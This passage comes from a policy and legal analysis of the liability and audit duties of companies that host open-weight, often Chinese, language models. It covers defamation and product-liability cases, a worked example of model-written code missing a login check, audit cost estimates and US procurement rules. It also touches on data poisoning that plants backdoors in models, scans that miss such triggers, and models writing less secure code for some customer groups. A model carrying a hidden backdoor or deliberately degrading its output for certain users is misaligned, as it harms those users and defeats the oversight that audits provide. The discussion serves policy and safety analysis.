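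Other defendants are still contesting the point. In a group of Californian cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Google argued in May 2026 that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing output (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). A host that charges businesses per token has a better case that it provides a service than the maker of a consumer app.

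Winning that argument doesn't rule out liability for negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features in March 2026, even though the court wouldn't extend product liability to them.

### False statements about people

Defamation law may apply if a model makes damaging false statements, for example by calling an exiled dissident a convicted fraudster. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations from its chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, and says the chatbot's output confirmed this. A chatbot's output about itself is poor evidence, but the judge declined to dismiss the theory before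 Google had disclosed any documents.

OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia in May 2025, at a later stage. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce errors showed it wasn't negligent. A host that does no testing would have less evidence that it wasn't negligent.

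Political slant that defames nobody is much harder to sue over. The Constitution may also protect it as speech, although AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports that the judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

### Whether Section 230 protects generated output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. It doesn't protect a company that helped create the content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to the magazine Reason.

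Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) covers the closest rulings, from two Californian cases in which fraudsters advertised worthless investments on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. In March, the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because wording the tool added was "still the creation of Meta" even if the fraudsters had inspired it. On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Meta won *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims. The March reasoning is still useful to other claimants, but it doesn't bind other courts.

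Unlike Meta, a host could argue that all the content came from the developer and the customer, because the host neither trained the model nor wrote the prompt. But the developer supplied only weights, and the answer didn't exist until the host's machine produced it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases, describes the protection of newer generative features as "an issue of first impression", so a host shouldn't count on that protection. Section 230 also wouldn't excuse the host's own statements about its service.

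### What hosts claim about their models

A host that carelessly gives a business customer false information may be liable for negligent misrepresentation, which can cover purely financial loss if the customer reasonably relied on the information. If the host knew the statement was false, the claim is fraud. A half-truth can be enough for either claim. For example, "We tested this model for code security" is misleading if the host leaves out that the test went badly.

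Vague assurances expose the host to less liability but are less useful to the customer. In *Bouck*, the judge found that Meta's terms of service described preventing fraud only as an aspiration, not a promise. A builder that wants a remedy should get the specific tests written into its contract.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead customers about something important. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. A host that describes a model as free of bias or backdoors runs the same risk. Private customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar laws, and state officials are using them against AI companies. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, alleging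 that it broke the state's consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and eight other states brought coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### A photo album with no login check

Suppose a start-up in Lyon sells an online photo album to Tibetan families in Europe. It uses a Chinese open-weight model, served by a host in Paris, to write the code. The model leaves out the login check on the administrator's page, as happened with the web application in CrowdStrike's test, and nobody at the start-up notices. In March 2027, an attacker copies all 10,000 users' photos and deletes the originals. The table compares liability for these events in France, assuming it has adopted the directive by then, and in the United States.

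| Loss | Amount | EU product liability | Other EU claims | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private photos of 6,000 users without backups, at €80 each to recover | €480,000 | Yes | Consumer contract with the start-up | Uncertain, as courts disagree on lost data |
| Photos that 3,000 users needed partly for work, at €300 each | €900,000 | No | Contract or negligence | Uncertain, for the same reason |
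| Stolen copies of everyone's photos | Not estimated | No | Data protection law | Negligence or state privacy law, if users can show a real injury |
| The start-up's refunds and lost sales | €500,000 | No | Its contract with the host, or misrepresentation | Its contract with the host, or misrepresentation |

The directive covers about a quarter of the €1.88 million. The remaining 1,000 users had backups and spent nothing.

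The users' easiest claim is against the start-up, which made the app. Under the directive, they don't have to show that the start-up was careless, and an album that lets strangers into the administrator's page is plainly defective. To hold the host liable, the users would have to argue that the model service was a defective product. Arguing that the generated code was a defective component is less promising, because the directive excludes mere source code. In an American negligence case, the start-up would clearly owe its users a duty of care. It is arguable whether the host would owe one to people it had never dealt with, although the harm was foreseeable.

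The users could describe the model's defect in two ways. They could say that it writes insecure code too often. That would explain the missing login check, but every model writes some insecure code, and the host would reply that programmers are supposed to review it. Or they could say that the model writes worse code for Tibetan customers. Nobody expects that from a coding tool, so it looks much more like a defect, but the users would then have to show that the difference in treatment caused the missing login check.

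CrowdStrike's rates of vulnerable code for R1 (19% with no customer named, 27.2% for the Tibetan control system) illustrate the difficulty. Assuming the mention of Tibet never made code safer, the probability that it caused the flaw in a given vulnerable program is

(27.2 − 19) / 27.2 ≈ 30%

American civil courts generally require a probability of more than 50%, so the rate would have to be more than double the baseline. In the EU, the court would presume causation once the users proved the defect and showed that the damage was typical of it, but the host could cite the 30% figure to rebut the presumption.

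Rerunning the start-up's exact prompts would give far better evidence than an average over other people's tasks. If the login check were missing in 18 of 20 runs that mentioned Tibetan families and in 4 of 20 that didn't, the probability that the mention caused the omission would be (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9, or about 78%. The experts could rerun the prompts only if the start-up had kept them and the host had kept the same weights and settings.

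The host's terms probably limit its liability to the past year's fees, say €24,000, and require a person to review all code. The limit would usually hold between the host and the start-up unless the host had acted dishonestly or been grossly negligent. It would not affect the users' product liability claims, because the directive forbids contracts from limiting them. In the United States, the limit would not bind the users either, because they never agreed to the host's terms, though a clear warning to the start-up could help the host show that it took reasonable care.

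The terms may also include an indemnity, a promise by the start-up to reimburse the host for users' claims. But the start-up may have no money left to honour this promise after losing €500,000 and most of its customers. If both companies are liable under the directive, either may have to pay the users the full €480,000, so the host would have to pay whatever the start-up couldn't. The host should therefore check that its customers have insurance. A small host, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, can also have the start-up agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from the host for defective software built into the app.

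### How a prior audit changes the result

The host's position depends on what it knew before the attack and what it did about it.

| What the host did | EU product liability | Negligence | Contract and misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Ignorance is no defence if known methods would have found the fault | Depends on whether a reasonable host would have tested | Little risk, unless it implied that it had |
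| Tested well and found nothing | Helps to rebut a presumption of defect | Good evidence of care | Safe if it described the test accurately |
| Found worse code for Tibetan customers and told the start-up | Still liable if the service was defective | Strong against the start-up, less so against users | Usually safe |
| Found it and said nothing | The same compensation, but much easier for users to prove | Very weak | Possible fraud, and the liability limit may fail |

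Under the directive, neither a careful audit nor the lack of one excuses a host from liability for a defective product. Users receive the same compensation whether the host was unaware of the defect or knew about it from a test and kept quiet. But if the host knew, the court can order it to produce the test result, which would be strong evidence of the defect.

Testing matters much more in negligence claims. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a code test costs $20,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing a $1 million loss, the expected saving is $50,000, and the host should have run it. Courts rarely have such exact figures. A host could also point out that few of its competitors run these tests, which helps its defence but isn't decisive, because a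 whole industry can be careless.

Relying on automated checks doesn't remove the problem. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, and the judge replied that Meta "does not now get to claim it had no idea what was going on". Goldman criticises this as a superficial treatment of what a machine can be said to know. Even so, a host whose scanner had flagged a model would be unwise to claim ignorance because no employee had read the alert.

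Concealing a finding is therefore worse for a host than not testing in almost every kind of claim. The exception is the EU product liability claim, where a host that concealed a finding and one that never tested owe the same amount. In the United States, concealment can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct, so a host that does not intend to act on bad results has a reason not to look for them, particularly there. A host prepared to warn customers or withdraw a model has much less reason to avoid testing.

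Warning the start-up might not end the host's responsibility to users. If the host knew that the model kept leaving out login checks for Tibetan customers, a court could decide that a line in the documentation wasn't enough and that the host should have blocked such work or required a security scan. The host should keep the warning, the test results and proof of when it sent them for at least ten years, because a user may still be able to sue after the model has gone out of service.

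## Whether auditing should be a duty

Neither the AI Act nor American law generally requires a host to test a model for hidden behaviour before selling access to it. A law could require hosts to run documented tests and tell customers the results. A stricter law could also forbid them to sell models that fail. The case for requiring testing and disclosure is much stronger than the case for adding a ban.

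### The case for a duty on hosts

The host already has the weights and the machines to run them. This matters most for backdoor scans, which a customer with only API access can't run. It matters less for political and coding tests, which anyone who can send the model questions can run. The better argument for having the host run those tests is that testing once is cheaper. If 1,000 application builders use a model, one set of tests by the host can serve them all, and most of them would never run their own.

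End users, like the traveller asking about her booking, can't test at all.

Competition also discourages voluntary testing. A host that publishes a bad result may lose customers to a rival that serves the same weights and publishes nothing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* claims that only one major provider has publicly said it tested a specific Chinese model: Microsoft, with DeepSeek-R1. The article overlooks Microsoft's later statements about other DeepSeek models, but it found no similar claim from Amazon or Google. A duty would apply to careful and careless hosts alike. It would also weaken the incentive some hosts have under liability law not to look for faults.

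### Objections and replies

Unlike the application builder, the host usually doesn't know what the model will be used for, so it can't decide whether a fault matters. It can still measure the fault. A model's refusal rate on questions about Tibet is the same for a history tutor as for a booking assistant, and each builder needs that figure to judge its own case. The host's limited knowledge is a reason not to ask it to test every possible use, such as medical advice in Latvian, so builders would still have to test their own products.

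Small hosts might leave the market if audits were mandatory. ACT (2026), a trade association for app makers, raised a similar concern that federal AI contracts would burden small firms disproportionately. A law could exempt small hosts, but customers seeking the lowest price would then have a reason to switch to them, and the same weights would still be sold untested. Sharing the cost of audits between hosts would be better than an exemption.

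Customers might also switch to a less careful host or run the model themselves. Fedasiuk warns that every layer of compliance risks pushing developers towards less regulated services, including Chinese ones with no screening. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the weights are free and a customer who leaves loses the host's filters as well as its tests. Few would leave over a few dollars, but many would if the law took away a popular model. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against bans and pass marks than against testing and disclosure. Published results would also help people who run the model themselves.

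Tests can give false assurance, especially backdoor scans, which miss many kinds of trigger. Fedasiuk accepts that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. A law could require hosts to publish what their tests might have missed and forbid them to advertise a model as safe because it passed. Some customers will ignore the caveats. But many probably already assume that somebody has checked the model, so saying nothing about testing can mislead them too.

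The last objection is that the fault comes from the developer, who could fix it once for everybody. Where the law can reach the developer, it should require the developer to test too. But many developers of open-weight models are in China, and a developer may not know about the fault. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A stranger could put that many documents on the web, where a developer in any country could collect them. Hosts also change the precision, template and filters, and the developer can't test those changes.

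### What an audit might cost

This kind of audit has no established public price, so the figures below are only an illustration. They assume that staff cost $800 a day and an eight-chip server rents for $30 an hour.

| Test | Staff days | Server hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, template and equality test | 2 | 10 | $1,900 |
| Political questions in two languages | 10 | 50 | $9,500 |
| Code for seven types of customer | 23 | 50 | $19,900 |
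| Two backdoor scans | 5 | 100 | $7,000 |
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks and hijacking | 12 | 70 | $11,700 |
| Total | 52 | 280 | $50,000 |

The servers account for only $8,400 of this. Most of the money pays people to check translations, read programs and investigate odd results.

The audit costs $5 per customer for a host with 10,000 customers using the model, and $1,000 per customer for a host with 50. A host that adds 30 models a year would spend $1.5 million, which is 1.5% of a $100 million turnover but 75% of a $2 million one. The small host would have to cut its catalogue drastically or close.

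Now suppose 20 hosts sell the same model. Auditing it separately would cost them $1 million in total. They could instead share one audit of the published weights, with each host spending $8,000 on an equality test and a short repeat of the other tests on its own copy:

$50,000 + 20 × $8,000 = $210,000

That is $10,500 per host, or $210 per customer for the host with 50 customers and about $1 for the one with 10,000. The local check is worth paying for because behaviour can differ between copies, as it did between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Perplexity's retrained model.

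These sums leave out retesting after updates. They also depend on all 20 hosts taking part, and a host that could read the published results for free would have little reason to contribute. A small levy on every host or public funding would solve that.

### Who should run the audit

| | Shared public audit | Certification | Audit by each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest in total | A fee for each version | Highest in total, because hosts repeat the same work |
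| Coverage | Published weights of major models, without hosts' changes | The version the applicant submits | The copy customers use, with its filters |
| Incentives | No sales to protect, but political pressure over targets and timing | Certifiers want repeat business from the companies they judge | Hosts profit from good results |

The main risk with a public audit is that officials delay publishing the results. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then "languished internally for months" because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) recommends that the department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. That is feasible for automated tests, but the coding test above took 23 staff days.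 Finishing it in three days would take about eight people, so the full results would probably have to come later.

Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. At $50,000 each, that would pay for 1,200 audits a year. This figure overstates how many audits CAISI could run, because it has other work and its tests of dangerous capabilities are probably much more expensive. Still, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing the few dozen models that hosts sell most.

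Fedasiuk suggests a certification scheme modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that tests electrical goods for safety. Electrical goods change little after they leave the factory, but a host can change a model's precision or system prompt in an afternoon, so a certificate would have to name the exact weights and settings and lapse when either changed. Certifiers who depend on fees also have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

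A host that audits its own service can choose easy questions. A common set of questions would help, but developers would soon train their models on it. The auditor should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. The best arrangement is probably a shared public audit and a short local check, with an outside body repeating some of the local checks without warning.

### Country, legal exposure or behaviour

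Most American proposals single out Chinese models, so they need a rule for which models count. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, tried two rules in 2026 while drafting a contract clause on AI.

Its March draft judged AI systems by nationality. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, it barred contractors from using foreign AI systems, including any components developed by non-US companies. That would have excluded Mistral's French models as well as Alibaba's.

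The June draft relied more on legal exposure, meaning a government's power to give a company orders. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that under the draft, contractors had to favour models from companies incorporated in the United States, and no foreign government could be in a position to compel disclosure of government data. The draft also ruled out core components from companies under an adversary government's direction, influence or control.

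The 2024 US ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software is a precedent. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department found the risk unacceptable, however well the product worked, because Russian law required the company to cooperate with the intelligence services.

Legal exposure is a better criterion than nationality, because it gives a reason to treat a developer in Hangzhou differently from one in Paris. But it suits antivirus software better than downloaded weights. Kaspersky had privileged access to its users' computers, while Alibaba can't reach a copy of Qwen on a server in Virginia. The remaining risk is that someone may have ordered Alibaba to plant something before release, or may order it to plant something in the next version.

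A behaviour rule would apply the same tests to every model, whatever its origin. The table shows how all three rules, in their simplest form, would apply to models that an American host might serve.

| Model | Country rule | Legal-exposure rule | Behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen under its own name | Excludes it | Excludes it | Depends on the results |
| The same files, renamed in Texas | Excludes it if someone traces the origin | Excludes it if someone traces the origin | Same results as Qwen |
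| Qwen retrained in Texas | Unclear when it becomes American | Unclear who counts as the developer | Needs new tests |
| A French model | Excludes it | Probably allows it | Depends on the results |
| An American model with its refusals removed | Allows it | Allows it | Fails the safeguard tests |

Renaming a model defeats either origin-based rule unless somebody discloses or discovers the source, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2. Retrained models are even harder to classify by origin. Composer 2 is mostly Cursor's own training on top of Kimi, a Chinese model, so a rule covering any Chinese component would exclude it, while a rule based on where most of the training took place would allow it. A behaviour rule avoids this dispute because it requires the retrained copy to be tested as a new model.

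The behaviour rule also has a serious weakness. If Qwen had a backdoor that the tests couldn't find, it would pass under both names. Legal exposure affects how likely a backdoor is and who might use it, so it is a fair reason to test a model more thoroughly, and perhaps to keep it out of weapons or power-grid controls, where one missed backdoor could be catastrophic. For a booking assistant or a maths tool, measured behaviour is a much better basis for a rule than legal exposure.

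### What American rules require now

None of the main federal restrictions on Chinese models stops an ordinary commercial host from selling them or requires it to audit them.

The most prominent restriction is the Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order took effect when issued, but agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. That period ended on 22 September, before the public notice appeared, if it began on 24 July, or ends on 19 December if it began on publication. The order doesn't cover national security systems. The defence act for 2026 separately bans DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems, as AGORA's *National Defense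 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* records.

Most of the department's reasons concern data reaching servers in China, which doesn't happen when an American host runs the weights. Only the warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to a downloaded copy. But the order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It is unclear whether that includes Microsoft's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, or a Llama model trained on R1's answers.

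A host is affected if it sells to these agencies, directly or through a contractor. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts describes the first public order under the same 2018 law, issued in September 2025 against the software company Acronis. The order barred contractors with new or modified contracts from supplying Acronis products to the agencies it covered. The DeepSeek order presumably works the same way.

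GSA's final contract clause, in effect since 19 October, comes closer to requiring an audit. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it lets the government test a contractor's language model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors. The contractor must report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. It can't reliably notice such a change without testing the model before and after.

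The clause applies when the government buys a language model and the model handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that deploy or operate the model. A host running Qwen behind a contractor's product for a federal agency would therefore have these duties, but only for that work.

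GSA also kept some requirements about foreign control. Will reports that contractors needn't pass these on for models whose developers publish their code and training data, but must for those released only as weights, which include most of the Chinese models. Open data lets outsiders look for tampering, though finding 250 poisoned documents among billions would be difficult. Nvidia told GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has an interest in that principle because it sells chips to run models from any country. The principle would put more duties on hosts, since the data passes through them.

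Congress has considered two further measures on AI models, but neither is described as including a duty for commercial hosts. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from foreign adversaries on federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). It had not passed by 19 October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on 6 September that another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. That bill had not yet become law.

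### The proposals compared

Just Security's article makes the proposal aimed most directly at hosts. Government and industry would write standards for testing models for jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Hosts would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal contracts would later require them, as happened with earlier government guidance on protecting sensitive information. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to decide which models to restrict, and could bar American companies from hosting them.

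Just Security's article claims that a model from any country would count as safe if it passed the tests. But passing wouldn't show that a model is safe, because backdoor scans can miss hidden behaviour. The alignment test is also one-sided, because a model that repeated the US government's false claims would pass it. The article predicts that no Chinese model "would come close" to meeting the standards, which nobody has written yet, and calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". An independent body should choose the tests and apply them to American models too. CNAS also recommends best practices for cloud companies that serve other developers' models, but the article's author had recently written a report for CNAS on these threats, so the two proposals don't independently support each other.

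Fedasiuk prefers labels and retraining to a ban, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Labels are cheap, but Fedasiuk admits that disclosure "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent". Just Security calls labels meaningless without public evaluations. That criticism is fair when a label gives only the model's country of origin, but a label that gives the model's refusal rate on Chinese politics is useful. Retraining works on most refusals, but testing the result adds to the cost.

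In April 2026, Fedasiuk also proposed minimum safety scores for any model on American cloud services, and expected this rule to exclude many Chinese models. If applied fairly, the rule could exclude American models as well, since weak safeguards are common among open-weight models. It could also hurt cyber defenders by removing models they use. Shopifreaks reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in of its own systems in July after leading American models refused to process the attack commands.

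Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, suggests that each country rate models for appropriate uses, much as it rates films. This would account for faults that are trivial in one product and serious in another. But models, unlike films, can change after they are rated, and a host can't enforce a rating when it doesn't know what its customers are building. Countries would also disagree about ratings, and a Chinese board might well give a model a lower rating for discussing Tiananmen accurately.

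Booz Allen wants to ban Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. The harm a missed backdoor could do may justify a ban for the most dangerous systems, but it would not protect other customers. It could also lead an agency to choose a worse model, since Kimi, a Chinese model, wrote the least vulnerable code in Booz Allen's tests.

The House committees recommend both bans and ways to learn more about models. Their 12 recommendations include a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluations of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bans would cover federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal use, according to Bot Mutiny. A provenance standard would help hosts trace renamed copies of a faulty model, so it would be useful under any of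 the three rules, though it wouldn't show how a model behaves.

The committees' chairmen justify acting early by pointing to Huawei. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the company's network equipment. The comparison fits models built into larger systems better than it fits most hosted ones. DoorDash, for instance, expects to switch models for most of its uses far faster than a phone company could replace radios on thousands of towers.

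A broad ban would also be expensive in the meantime. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members benefit from cheap models, but so do their customers, and a duty to test and disclose would preserve most of that benefit for both.
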